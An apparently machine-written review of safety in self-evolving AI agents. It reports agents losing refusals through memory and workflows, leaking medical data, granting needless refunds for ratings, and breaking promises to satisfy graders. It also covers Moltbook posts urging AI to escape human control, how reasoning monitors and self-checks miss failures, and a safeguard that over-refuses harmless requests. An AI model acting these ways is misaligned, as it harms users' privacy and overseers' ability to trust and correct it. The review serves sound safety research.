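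AFlow is a program that searches for the workflow, or arrangement of model calls, that scores best on a task. After 20 rounds of search on coding problems, the best workflow had Qwen2.5-72B write three separate solutions and then choose one. With this workflow, the refusal rate on malicious coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

Much of this drop may come from giving the model three attempts at each request. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the workflow refuses only when all three do, it refuses just 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the close match with 5.6% is partly luck. The selection step can make matters worse by favouring detail. In one case, it passed over a harmless simulation that only printed messages and chose a program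 that communicated with an attacker's server. The model was no more likely than before to help with malware on any one attempt, but the workflow ran three attempts and kept the most complete answer.

### Paired agents in SEABench

Comparing an agent before and after self-evolution can't show whether a particular failure came from what it learned or from chance. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) therefore ran two agents side by side, only one of which could rewrite part of its harness. Both acted as personal assistants to a fictional user and had access to 89 files of emails, calendars, health records, bank details and similar data.

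The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks. In the first five tasks, the evolving agent may change its instructions, its memory or its tools, depending on the sequence. The researchers then prevent further changes and test safety on the other five tasks. The agent receives feedback on whether it completed each task but never on whether it acted safely. For example, preparing for a medical appointment may require an agent to combine a calendar entry, an email and an insurance record. If it saves a rule to include all the relevant information it can find, it may later send medical details to an employer.

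On the final set of 720 safety tests, the evolving agents failed 316, or 43.9%, and the fixed agents failed none. The zero results from how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They began with 12 candidates for each set of five and kept ones that the fixed agent had passed. A language model then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the evolving agent failed and the fixed agent passed. Selecting tests by one agent's passes can create a gap even between identical agents. If two agents each fail 30% of tests at random and researchers keep only the tests that the second passed, the first will still fail 30% of them and the second will fail none.

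Comparing results across all the candidate tests is fairer. In 3,435 attempts each, the evolving agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the fixed agents 833 times (24.3%). Both failed on 591 candidates, only the evolving agent failed on 514, and only the fixed agent failed on 242. Self-evolution therefore raised the number of failures by about a third, but the fixed agents also failed on more than half of the candidates that the evolving agents failed on.

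Even this comparison probably overstates the effect, because tests were rewritten to find ones that separated the two agents. Many candidates are also versions of the same test, so they provide less independent evidence than 3,435 unrelated tests would. The benchmark is good evidence that self-evolution can cause such failures, but it can't show how often they would happen in ordinary use.

In the final tests, agents that had changed their tools failed 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those that had changed their instructions and 37.1% for those that had changed their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when instructed to in a later task, instead of by default. The evolving agents also completed more of the safety-test tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%, so some of the extra failures may have come from doing more.

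Das and colleagues tested newer models than the other studies of misevolution did. Kimi K2.5 failed 60.8% of the final tests, Grok 4.3 failed 40.8% and GPT 5.6 Luna failed 30.0%. Kimi K2.5 also rewrote the tests and judged all the answers, which makes the ranking less reliable.

### Forgetting, habits and misplaced lessons

When self-training changes a model's weights, catastrophic forgetting is a natural explanation for lost refusals. Training on mathematics adjusts weights that also support refusals, and includes no harmful requests that would correct the damage. Liu and colleagues found evidence for this in a small set of internal features, less than 2% of the total, that contribute to refusals. Switching these features off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing random features had no consistent effect. When the researchers penalised changes to the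 refusal features during self-training, the models kept refusing over 95% of harmful requests and still improved at their tasks. This suggests that, at least in small models, the lost refusals were a side effect of training and not necessary for better reasoning. Whether a closed loop must eventually lose its safety training is a separate theoretical question.

Forgetting can't explain the failures of agents with fixed weights. They still have their original ability to refuse, and they refuse again when the memories are removed. Something in the context must outweigh that ability.

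One possible explanation is that the agent picks up a habit of completing tasks, because its memory of harmless work consists almost entirely of examples in which it went ahead. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding memories of 50 harmful tasks. When the memories showed the agent refusing, the attack success rate rose much less, but GPT-4o also completed fewer harmless tasks. When they showed the agent carrying out the harmful tasks, the attack success rate kept rising. Memory can therefore make an agent more likely to act or to refuse, depending on the examples it contains.

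Another possible cause is that the agent applies a specific lesson, such as the rule about refunds, in the wrong setting. In that case, only memories with relevant content should weaken refusals, whereas if the cause is a general habit, memories of any completed task should do so.

The evidence supports both explanations, habit and misplaced lessons. Strategies for fixing bugs halved the coding agent's refusals even though they contain no instructions for writing malware, which suggests a habit. Misplaced lessons would explain most of the failures that Das and colleagues describe, since these depend on a particular rule or tool. When Zhao and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's failures on BrowserART, 50% involved routine steps and 45% involved actions that were dangerous only in the new setting. Their control with longer instructions can't separate the two explanations because it removed all the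 memories. A better test would replace the relevant memories with equally long ones from unrelated tasks.

### Selection and reward-seeking

Training can also weaken a safe behaviour because that behaviour tends to appear in responses that score badly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait. For a trait that anyone can read off from a response, the equation reduces to

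ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, T is the average of s over the model's responses, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies a response's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive when responses with the trait gain probability and negative when they lose it.

Suppose an agent asks for confirmation in 20% of its responses. If a training step multiplies the probability of each of these responses by 0.9 and that of every other response by 1.025, the share falls to 18%. The covariance between asking for confirmation and the multiplier is −0.02, which matches the change. The share falls because asking for confirmation happens to be less common in the responses that score well, even though the reward has no term for it.

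The equation holds for any update, so it describes a change without explaining what caused it. Soubki and colleagues found a cause in one case. They trained a model with only half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions, each with four possible answers and a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost every hint, including wrong ones. Following a hint that is right half the time works better than guessing among four answers, so training can produce this behaviour even in a model that has no concept of a grader.

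A more capable model might learn to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. This model is seeking reward without hacking it, and its behaviour looks exactly as intended.

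Because good behaviour can have either motive, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They made two copies of each of several saved versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a capabilities training run without safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

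| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew from 16 points to 78. In separate coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers, but their choices between authorities other than the grader changed little. Reinforcement learning apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just more willing to believe whatever it read.

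This finding matters for self-evolving models because many of them learn by reinforcement from a grader that scores only task success. But the experiment doesn't show a loss of safety training, since these versions of o3 had none. The model, which dates from 2025, also wasn't self-evolving, because its graders were external.

It is unclear how widely the result applies. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. *Physics of RL* suggests why models might differ. In its mathematical toy model, more varied training favours reward-seeking, because reasoning about the grader helps in every environment, while a specialised habit helps only in some. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which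 training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such explanations on real models.

Reward-seeking and forgetting should also produce different results on a safety test. A model that has forgotten how to refuse should comply with harmful requests whether or not there are signs of a grader. A reward-seeking model should comply only where there are signs that compliance will be rewarded, and it may refuse everything when it detects a safety test. The falling refusal rates in small self-trained models therefore fit forgetting better, but they don't rule out reward-seeking in larger models, where a high refusal rate could result only from the model detecting that the test rewards refusal.

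## Whether a closed loop must lose its safety training

The refusal losses in these experiments came from particular models and training methods, so a better method might avoid them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that no method can do so in a fully closed system. They claim that a society of AI agents faces a trilemma, because it can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human input and lasting safety. To stay safe, it would have to stop evolving or accept human correction.

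### The steps of the proof

The proof treats the system as a probability distribution over everything it might write. A second distribution, the target π*, gives each piece of text the probability it would have if the system met human safety standards perfectly. Nobody can write π* down, but the proof needs it only as a reference point. Wang and colleagues measure the loss of safety in round t by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

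D(π*‖Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) log[π*(z)/Pₜ(z)]

where Pₜ(z) is the probability that the system produces text z. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match, and grows as the system gives less probability to text that the target favours.

In each round, the agents draw N samples from Pₜ and train to make those samples more likely. The system is isolated if, once its current weights Θₜ are known, knowing π* as well would not help to predict the next weights. Information about human standards then enters only through the starting weights and passes down a chain:

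π* → Θ₀ → Θ₁ → Θ₂ → …

The data-processing inequality, which also limits what a closed loop can learn about the world, gives

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

In this argument, the information gets lost through sampling. If a safe behaviour has probability p, the chance that none of the N samples contains it is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 1 in 1,000 and N is 1,000, that chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Training on samples that lack the behaviour does nothing directly to maintain it. Wang and colleagues expect it to become rarer, which makes it more likely to be missing from the next round too.

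### What the inequality leaves open

Under the inequality, information about human standards can't rise, but it can stay constant, as it does when a system copies its weights unchanged. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* makes the similar point that when a model learns from unlimited samples of its own output, the best possible fit is the distribution it already had. Any drift must come from finite samples, filters, rewards or imperfect training.

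The mathematics also has a gap. Mutual information measures how two varying quantities depend on each other, but Wang and colleagues define π* as a single fixed distribution. The mutual information is therefore zero in every round, and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0. Treating human standards as uncertain, and measuring how much information the weights contain about them, fixes this.

Even then, a model can have information about safety without behaving safely. Suppose people are equally likely to want a model to answer or refuse a certain kind of question, and the model has learned which they want but always does the opposite. Its weights contain one bit of information about the human standard, yet it is wrong every time. If a coin toss replaces this rule, the information falls to zero, but the model is wrong only half the time. So the inequality alone can't show that a system moves away from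 the target.

As in mathematics, a limit on information doesn't stop a model from working out the consequences of what it already knows. For example, a model that starts with a principle about medical privacy might work out what that principle implies for a new kind of record.

### Rare behaviours in finite samples

The 37% figure is correct, but it covers only the cases where the samples miss the behaviour. Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its 1,000 samples. In the 63% of cases where the behaviour appears, its probability rises to an average of about 1.6 in 1,000, so the overall average stays at 1 in 1,000. The danger, as in model collapse, is that a behaviour can't return once it has vanished. In this simple case, the chance that it has vanished reaches about 84% after ten rounds.

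Language models also generalise, so practice at refusing one kind of harmful request can maintain refusals of another. Wang and colleagues allow for this with an added assumption. If the samples contain neither the behaviour A nor anything close to it, then on average

Pₜ₊₁(A) ≤ (1 − η)Pₜ(A) + r_N

where η is between 0 and 1 and r_N is a remainder. The decay comes from this assumption, not from the inequality. With η = 0.1 and no remainder, a behaviour missing from 20 rounds in a row falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,200. With a remainder of only 0.0001, the formula lets it stay at 1 in 1,000 forever. Wang and colleagues don't say how large the remainder is. Their assumption also doesn't cover rounds in which the behaviour does appear, when training could make up the loss.

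The theorem starts from a system that already gives some safe behaviour, and everything similar, a probability of only about 1/N, while the target gives that behaviour a substantial probability. Wang and colleagues don't prove that every isolated system reaches this stage. Drawing 10,000 samples instead of 1,000 also reduces the chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour from 37% to about 1 in 22,000.

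More samples won't help if the loop never produces the relevant situations, as when a model trains itself only on mathematics. The decay assumption is plausible for such systems, and the measured declines in refusal are consistent with it.

Finite sampling can also remove rare harmful behaviours, so it is a more direct reason to expect a loss of variety than a loss of safety. The divergence doesn't distinguish between these two losses. Suppose the target spreads its probability evenly over four safe answers. A model that gives one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each is never harmful, but its divergence is 2.08. A model that gives each safe answer 20% of the time and a harmful answer 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.22.

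Wang and colleagues also use a thermodynamic analogy, comparing safety to a low-entropy state that decays in a closed system. But a model that repeats a single answer has the lowest possible entropy, and they count such repetition as a failure. One of their remedies raises entropy by making the agents' output more random. Their proof doesn't depend on the analogy.

### Frozen safety data and fixed checkers

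The theorem doesn't cover a system that developers seal off with a copy of its original safety examples, mixing some of them into every round of training. No person intervenes again, but whether the system counts as isolated depends on what belongs to its state. Wang and colleagues include only the agents' weights. Under that definition the system isn't isolated, because the stored examples reflect human standards and affect the next update. If the state includes the examples, the system is isolated, but its information about human standards can never fall below what the examples contain. The proof also requires the system to train only on fresh samples, which it no longer does. The same reasoning applies to a fixed checker.

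The impossibility result therefore applies to fewer systems than the phrase "complete isolation" suggests. Wang and colleagues propose several remedies that need no new information from people, including a verifier with fixed rules and regular comparisons with the original model. They also propose human review and fresh outside data.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* uses a simple model to show how much reference material might be enough. In each round, a share α of the new distribution comes from a fixed reference and the rest from the current model, so the distance from the reference is multiplied by 1 − α. The share can fall towards zero and the gap will still close, as long as the share doesn't fall too quickly. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a hundredth of the original gap remains after 99 rounds, but if they are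 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the gap never closes. Real training doesn't average distributions this neatly, and a frozen dataset can't cover every situation the system will meet.

The best practical evidence that safety training need not be lost comes from Liu and colleagues, who penalized changes to refusal features relative to the frozen starting model. In one test, they trained Gemma 2 2B for 5,000 steps, ten times as long as in their main experiments. With the penalty, the model still refused 95.8% of harmful requests, compared with 61.2% without it, and its capability score was only half a point lower. The model trained without the penalty had refused 75.4% after 500 steps in the main experiment, so longer training caused further losses, but at a slower rate.

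Information fixed at the start can therefore preserve refusals for a long run, but not indefinitely. The penalty may also make a model too cautious. At the penalty strength Liu and colleagues chose in tests on Llama 3.2 1B, the model refused up to 18% of harmless requests.

A fixed checker works only if the system can't change it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, in a model of self-modifying programs, some sequence of changes can rewrite any safety rule stored inside the program and the code that enforces it. The proof doesn't show that a system will follow such a sequence. Protection that the program can't remove therefore has to come from outside it, for example from hardware that the program can't modify.

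Even a protected checker may eventually force a choice between safety and improvement. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies checkers that classify each proposed update as safe or unsafe. To keep the total risk finite over unlimited rounds, such a checker has to become stricter. Under the risk limits covered by the proof, the expected number of good updates it accepts is then also finite. The result is about this kind of checker and doesn't show that every safe system must stop improving.

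### Twenty rounds with Qwen3-8B

Wang and colleagues also tested two systems of agents built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. The first used reinforcement learning and followed Dr. Zero, a method with a proposer and a solver. In the second, an agent discussed a topic with all the others in each round and saved a summary to memory.

After each round, the researchers tried to make the agents comply with 50 harmful requests with GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to a request. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the attack succeeded more often. Its accuracy also fell on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The memory system became vulnerable to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness declined faster.

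The attack already worked well before any self-evolution, with a starting score of 3.6, so the experiment measures a further weakening under attack, which may differ from the loss of ordinary refusals. The study also has no comparison group that received outside safety feedback, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline. Dr. Zero was designed for agents that search for information, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they removed the search tool, so outside text may have entered the loop.

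In the proof, agents train to reproduce samples of their own output, and neither system closely matches this. One uses reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, and the other stores text in memory. The results add to the evidence that self-evolution can weaken safety, but they don't test the theorem's mechanism.

### Moltbook was not a closed system

Wang and colleagues' other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They describe it as a closed system. In one thread they cite, agents joined "Crustafarianism", a joke religion about crustaceans. In others, agents praised a call by an account named WinWard for AI to escape human control, or added details to a plan for destroying civilisation. One agent repeated the same irrelevant compliment several times, and others took up a proposal to replace English with a compact symbolic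 language.

But people set up the agents, wrote the instructions that shaped their personalities and could prompt them at any time. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an article that calls the activity "more puppetry than autonomy". *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted on their own. The agents' software normally wakes them on a fixed schedule, so irregular posting suggests a person is prompting them. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted irregularly, and the rest were unclear. The first Crustafarian post came from an account with irregular timing. WinWard was one of four accounts that produced 32% of all comments, often within seconds of one another, which suggests automated posting by a single operator.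 The exact shares are uncertain because timing is an imperfect measure and Li gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first after a 44-hour shutdown.

A more basic problem is that reading Moltbook posts changes an agent's context and perhaps its stored notes, but not its weights. So even if the threads show agents influencing one another, they aren't evidence of what happens over repeated rounds of isolated training.

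Selected threads also don't establish a trend. *Agents in the Wild*, a study of 137,485 Moltbook posts, found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment. In one of Wang and colleagues' own examples, an agent posted what looked like a secret access key, and others responded safely by warning against using it and recommending that it be replaced.

### How later work treats the result

Some later papers repeat the strong conclusion. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of privacy among agents, calls the erosion of alignment "a mathematical inevitability". Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* describes how commentators similarly overstated a related theorem about capability. The theorem covers models trained on their own output with a vanishing supply of outside data, but the commentators turned it into a claim that AI can't improve itself.

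Surveys of the field are more cautious. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe a simpler way for safety to erode, in which an agent keeps updates that worked on one task, although that success is no evidence that they are safe elsewhere. They present this as a possible cause of drift and don't claim that usefulness and safety must conflict. Jiang leaves open whether a loop can stay safe when no human input reaches its goals, feedback, updates or actions. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) also lists an unsolved problem, which is to determine which safety properties can survive repeated updates and under what assumptions.

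In their introduction, Wang and colleagues make the weaker claim that safety "cannot be presumed to be a conserved quantity" in closed-loop systems. Their argument supports this, so developers need a mechanism that preserves refusals and tests that show it is working. The proof doesn't rule out such a mechanism, even one that receives no new human input after the loop starts.

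## How people can monitor and correct a model that keeps changing

Developers usually test a language model for safety before they release it, and the results stay useful because people use the same model that was tested. A self-evolving model keeps changing after the tests, so the results describe an earlier version. For example, if an agent passes its tests on Monday and adds 20 notes and two tools to its persistent state by Friday, nobody has tested the agent in use on Friday.

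A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the tested version of the system in use while a copy learns, and switching to the copy only after it passes the same tests. But then the system can't apply what it learns from one task to the next, which is a large part of the appeal of self-evolution. A system that applies its lessons immediately needs other safeguards.

### Where people can step in

People can act at five points in the cycle. In the simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent learned to give refunds in return for high ratings. The people running it could have stepped in as follows:

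- Before the agent started learning, they could have approved its goals and data, and made unjustified refunds lower its score.
- Before an update took effect, they could have checked it, and kept the record of the first unreasonable refund out of the agent's memory.
- After the update, they could have tested the new checkpoint with refund requests that break the company's rules.
- While the agent worked, they could have watched its behaviour, including the total it refunded each day.
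- Once they found the problem, they could have restored a version from before the first bad refund.

A company will find it hard to predict that training a model on customer ratings will lead it to give needless refunds. The company can easily notice that daily refunds have tripled, but by then it has already paid them.

### Approving an update before it takes effect

Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Exo*, built an approval step into an agent's software. Exo divides the harness into two layers. The agent can rewrite the first, which contains its prompts, its tools, its rules for using memory and even its procedure for deciding when to improve itself. It can't edit the second, which stores passwords and a full history of the agent's actions. This protected layer also contains a guardian, a program that decides whether a new version of the harness may run. If π is the current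 harness, π′ the proposed one and s the state of the system, then

next harness = π′ if G(s, π′) = 1, and π otherwise

where G is the guardian's test. Because the guardian runs separately, a faulty edit can't disable the check or the means of recovery. The agent can add to the history but can't change or delete earlier entries.

The protection this gives depends on what G tests. The default guardian checks only that the new code builds, meaning that a computer can turn it into a working program. A tool that sends medical records to the wrong person would pass. Krentsel and colleagues suggest stronger guardians for future work, such as a language model that inspects the code, trial runs in a copy of the environment, or a person who sees the proposed change and the evidence for it.

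Human approval would also take time. During one long run in an online game, the agent edited its harness 16 times. One person could review them all, but a company with 1,000 such agents would have 16,000 edits to review. Reviewers could concentrate on the riskiest edits, for example by checking a change to who receives an email more carefully than a change to how the agent summarises a log. Krentsel and colleagues say that how to match the effort of checking to the possible consequences is an open question.

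Exo still improved with the protected layer in place. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, it passed 96.9% of new tasks, the same share as an agent that couldn't edit itself, and cost 61% less. These runs don't show how much of that saving would remain under a stricter guardian.

### Readable notes and unreadable weights

An edit to Exo's harness appears as changed lines of code. A reviewer can compare them with the old version, run a new tool separately or delete it. After a weight update, people have to test the model's behaviour or examine its internal features, because they can't tell by reading the weights whether the model will still refuse a harmful request.

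Reviewers can still miss problems in text they can read. A careful reviewer could have spotted the fault in one of the tools that Das and colleagues found, which removed sensitive details only if the agent asked it to. But the same reviewer could have approved every one of the bug-fixing strategies that nearly halved the coding agent's refusals, because none of them was harmful by itself. Reading each change works best when the fault is in a particular note or tool, while a general shift in behaviour shows up only in tests of the whole agent.

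### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a checkpoint fails each safety test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes 300 tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. An agent with that failure rate would fail about 100 times a day if it handled 10,000 similar requests. A convenient approximation for the limit is 3/n, so showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

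Test results apply only to the version tested, so the model needs testing again after each update. With one update a day, 300 tests per update add up to 109,500 a year, and each day's tests still show only that the failure rate of that day's version is probably below 1%.

Repeated testing also gives bad checkpoints more chances to pass by luck. A checkpoint that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests in a 300-test check. If a system produces 20 such checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. With 100 such checkpoints, keeping that chance below 5% requires about 760 tests per checkpoint.

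These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and don't all measure the same thing. Three hundred rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than 300 different requests. If a system reuses the same tests and keeps only the checkpoints that pass, it gradually selects for passing those particular tests, so developers need to keep some tests out of the selection process. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would make the results unreliable, however many tests developers ran.

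Developers can run fewer tests when they know what has changed. After an edit to an email tool, they can focus on tasks that involve email, although the bug-fixing strategies show why they also need some unrelated tests. After a weight update, they have much less basis for skipping any tests.

The researchers tested the refund agent only every ten rounds, so a harmful habit could go undetected for almost ten rounds. Testing after every new memory would reveal the habit sooner but require ten times as many tests if the agent stored one memory per round.

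### Repairs that restore part of the lost safety

Shao and colleagues tried several simple fixes for the failures they had found. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions based on the current context. For the workflow that wrote three programs and chose one, they told the model to consider safety when choosing. The table shows the results in percent.

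| System and measure | Before self-evolution | After self-evolution | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, attack success rate | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Coding agent, refusal rate | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Workflow, attack success rate | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |
| Workflow, refusal rate | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

The instruction about memories reversed about 38% of the rise in attack success and 28% of the fall in refusals. On the 40 short histories that rewarded bad shortcuts, it reduced unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. These are useful gains from a few sentences of text, but the agent was still far less safe than it was without memories. The workflow repair reversed only about a fifth of the rise in attack success, perhaps because the model still had three attempts at each harmful request.

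A short round of safety training helped less when Shao and colleagues gave it to a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained itself with Absolute Zero. The share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Because Absolute Zero starts from base models, the result may not apply to a model that reliably refused harmful requests before self-training. A developer would also have to repeat the safety training after each period of self-training.

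The largest improvement came from telling agents to assess a software project's safety before turning it into a tool. Qwen3-235B's refusal rate for projects with hidden malicious code rose from 7.3% to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.7% to 68.5%. Both still failed to refuse about three in ten malicious projects. Every project in this test was malicious, so the results don't measure how often the agents would reject safe ones.

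Shao and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, two checks for tools that agents write themselves. A program would scan each new tool for known security flaws before the agent saved it, and a language model would judge whether the tool was safe each time the agent reused it in a new setting. The second check is needed because in many of the unsafe cases in their experiments, the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

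### Holding refusal features in place

The penalty that Liu and colleagues use during self-training, which they call circuit anchoring, preserved refusals much better than these repairs restored them. It has two stages. The first finds the internal features that make the model refuse. A transcoder, a separate network that imitates part of the model, describes the model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For a harmful request x, each feature gets the score

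α = f · ∂ log π(refusal | x)/∂f

where f is how active the feature is and the derivative measures how much a small increase in f raises the log-probability of a refusal. If f is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, the score is 0.6. Liu and colleagues calculated these scores for 1,429 prompts from three collections and kept the features that mattered in all three, so that the result wouldn't depend on the wording of one collection.

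The second stage takes place during self-training. At each step, the method compares the activity of these features in the current model with their activity in the original model on 64 sample prompts. It then updates the weights θ by

θ ← θ + η(g_task − λ · g_anchor)

Here g_task is the change that improves the model at its task, g_anchor is the change that would move the refusal features furthest from their original activity, η is the step size, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to the refusal features.

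The models still refused over 95% of the time on harmful requests that had not been used to find the features, so the protection extended to new requests. Liu and colleagues also tried a more conventional safeguard, in which a separate reward model penalised unsafe responses. It preserved less of the safety training and slowed the model's improvement at its tasks. Circuit anchoring's results were similar in a further test on a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

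The settings need care, however. The paper gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and in a test on the Llama model, a value of 0.5 kept the refusal rate at only about 90%. The method also requires access to the weights, a transcoder for the model and a starting model that already refuses reliably. It protects refusals of the kinds of request used to find the features, but many of the failures that Das and colleagues found involve no such request, as when an agent includes medical details in an otherwise legitimate message to an employer. The method also can't help with an agent that changes only its notes and tools, because the agent's weights don't change.

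### Watching an agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Das and colleagues tested whether this text could reveal harmful behaviour in time to stop it. They looked for risks in the reasoning, such as an unsupported guess or a private detail, and recorded where each one first appeared and where, if at all, the model corrected it. Agents that had evolved left 46.6% of these risks uncorrected, compared with 27.8% for agents that hadn't.

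Their monitor uses this difference. Two statistical classifiers pick out suspicious reasoning and the specific risk in it, and GPT 5.6 Sol then judges whether that risk is still likely to cause harm. On 192 examples set aside for testing, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%).

The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where harmful outputs should be much rarer than in this test. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 outputs are harmful. At the same rates, the monitor would catch about seven of them and also flag about 96 safe ones, so about 7% of its alarms would be correct. A company could use the monitor to choose which outputs to check more closely, but blocking everything it flagged would also block about a tenth of the agent's safe outputs.

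The monitor's success depended on what the agent had changed. It caught 9 of 10 harmful outputs (90.0%) from agents that had changed their instructions and 24 of 27 (88.9%) from those that had changed their memory, but only 23 of 42 (54.8%) from those that had changed their tools. The first two percentages are uncertain because they come from so few cases. The rate was lower for tools because an agent can reason innocently about using a harmful one. If a saved tool leaks private details, for example, the harm appears only when the tool runs, so a monitor would have to inspect the tool's code or the finished message to catch it.

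Das and colleagues tested the monitor only on Kimi K2.5, whose full reasoning they could read. They excluded Grok 4.3 because SpaceXAI encrypts its reasoning and the available summary mostly repeats the task. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

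### Whether agents notice their own failures

People can't watch every step of every agent, so a system also needs a way to alert them when it needs help. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested whether agents build reliable alarms for themselves. In their experiments, an agent wrote a program for a task, improved it over repeated runs and then left it to run on its own. The researchers told the agent to include checks on the assumptions behind the program's rules. If a check failed often enough, it raised an alarm.

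The researchers then changed the environment in ways the agent had not seen, and counted a failure when the program kept less than half of its original score. They compared the program's own checks with two outside monitors. One monitor raises an alarm when the number of successes falls below half its usual level. The other learns the normal range of many measurements from 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when they leave that range. The table shows the percentage of failures missed by the program's checks and by each monitor, for programs written by OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-6.1 Sol.

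| Task | Program's own checks | Success monitor | Normal-range monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 55 | 9 | 18 |
| Adjusting the capacity of an online service | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| AppWorld (daily report from several apps) | 89 | Not available | 61 |
| Craftax (survival game) | 0 | 25 | 0 |

In the video game Seaquest, the player's submarine rescues divers. One program that played the game checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. The researchers then made the divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check never ran, and the program rescued nobody without raising an alarm.

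The agents could usually fix these problems. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 unreported failures in Seaquest and all of those in the online service and AppWorld. In simulated ten-day Seaquest runs where the environment changed early, the program achieved 35% of its normal total without any repair. It achieved 46% when its own checks called the agent, and 81% when the normal-range monitor did. Using a perfect repairer instead of the agent, still called by the program's own checks, would have added only one percentage point to the 46%.

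When Cao and colleagues added a paragraph to Codex's instructions explaining that only a failed check would call the agent back, the share of failures that its new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. With the same paragraph, three weaker open models still missed 84% to 100% of failures in AppWorld. Codex's original problem was therefore mostly that the purpose of the checks was unclear, which a developer can correct, but the weaker models didn't write good checks even when told what they were for.

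Outside monitors have drawbacks too. Depending on the task, the normal-range monitor raised alarms in 40% to 100% of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. The success monitor is more selective, but it needs a result that the program can observe, and an AppWorld program has no way to check whether its report is correct.

The exact figures are uncertain because just five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in Seaquest, and Craftax produced only eight failures in total. The study also measures lost performance, which is easier to detect than unsafe behaviour. A success monitor would miss an agent that completes its tasks by granting needless refunds or sharing private data, because the agent's score would not drop.

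### Restoring an earlier version

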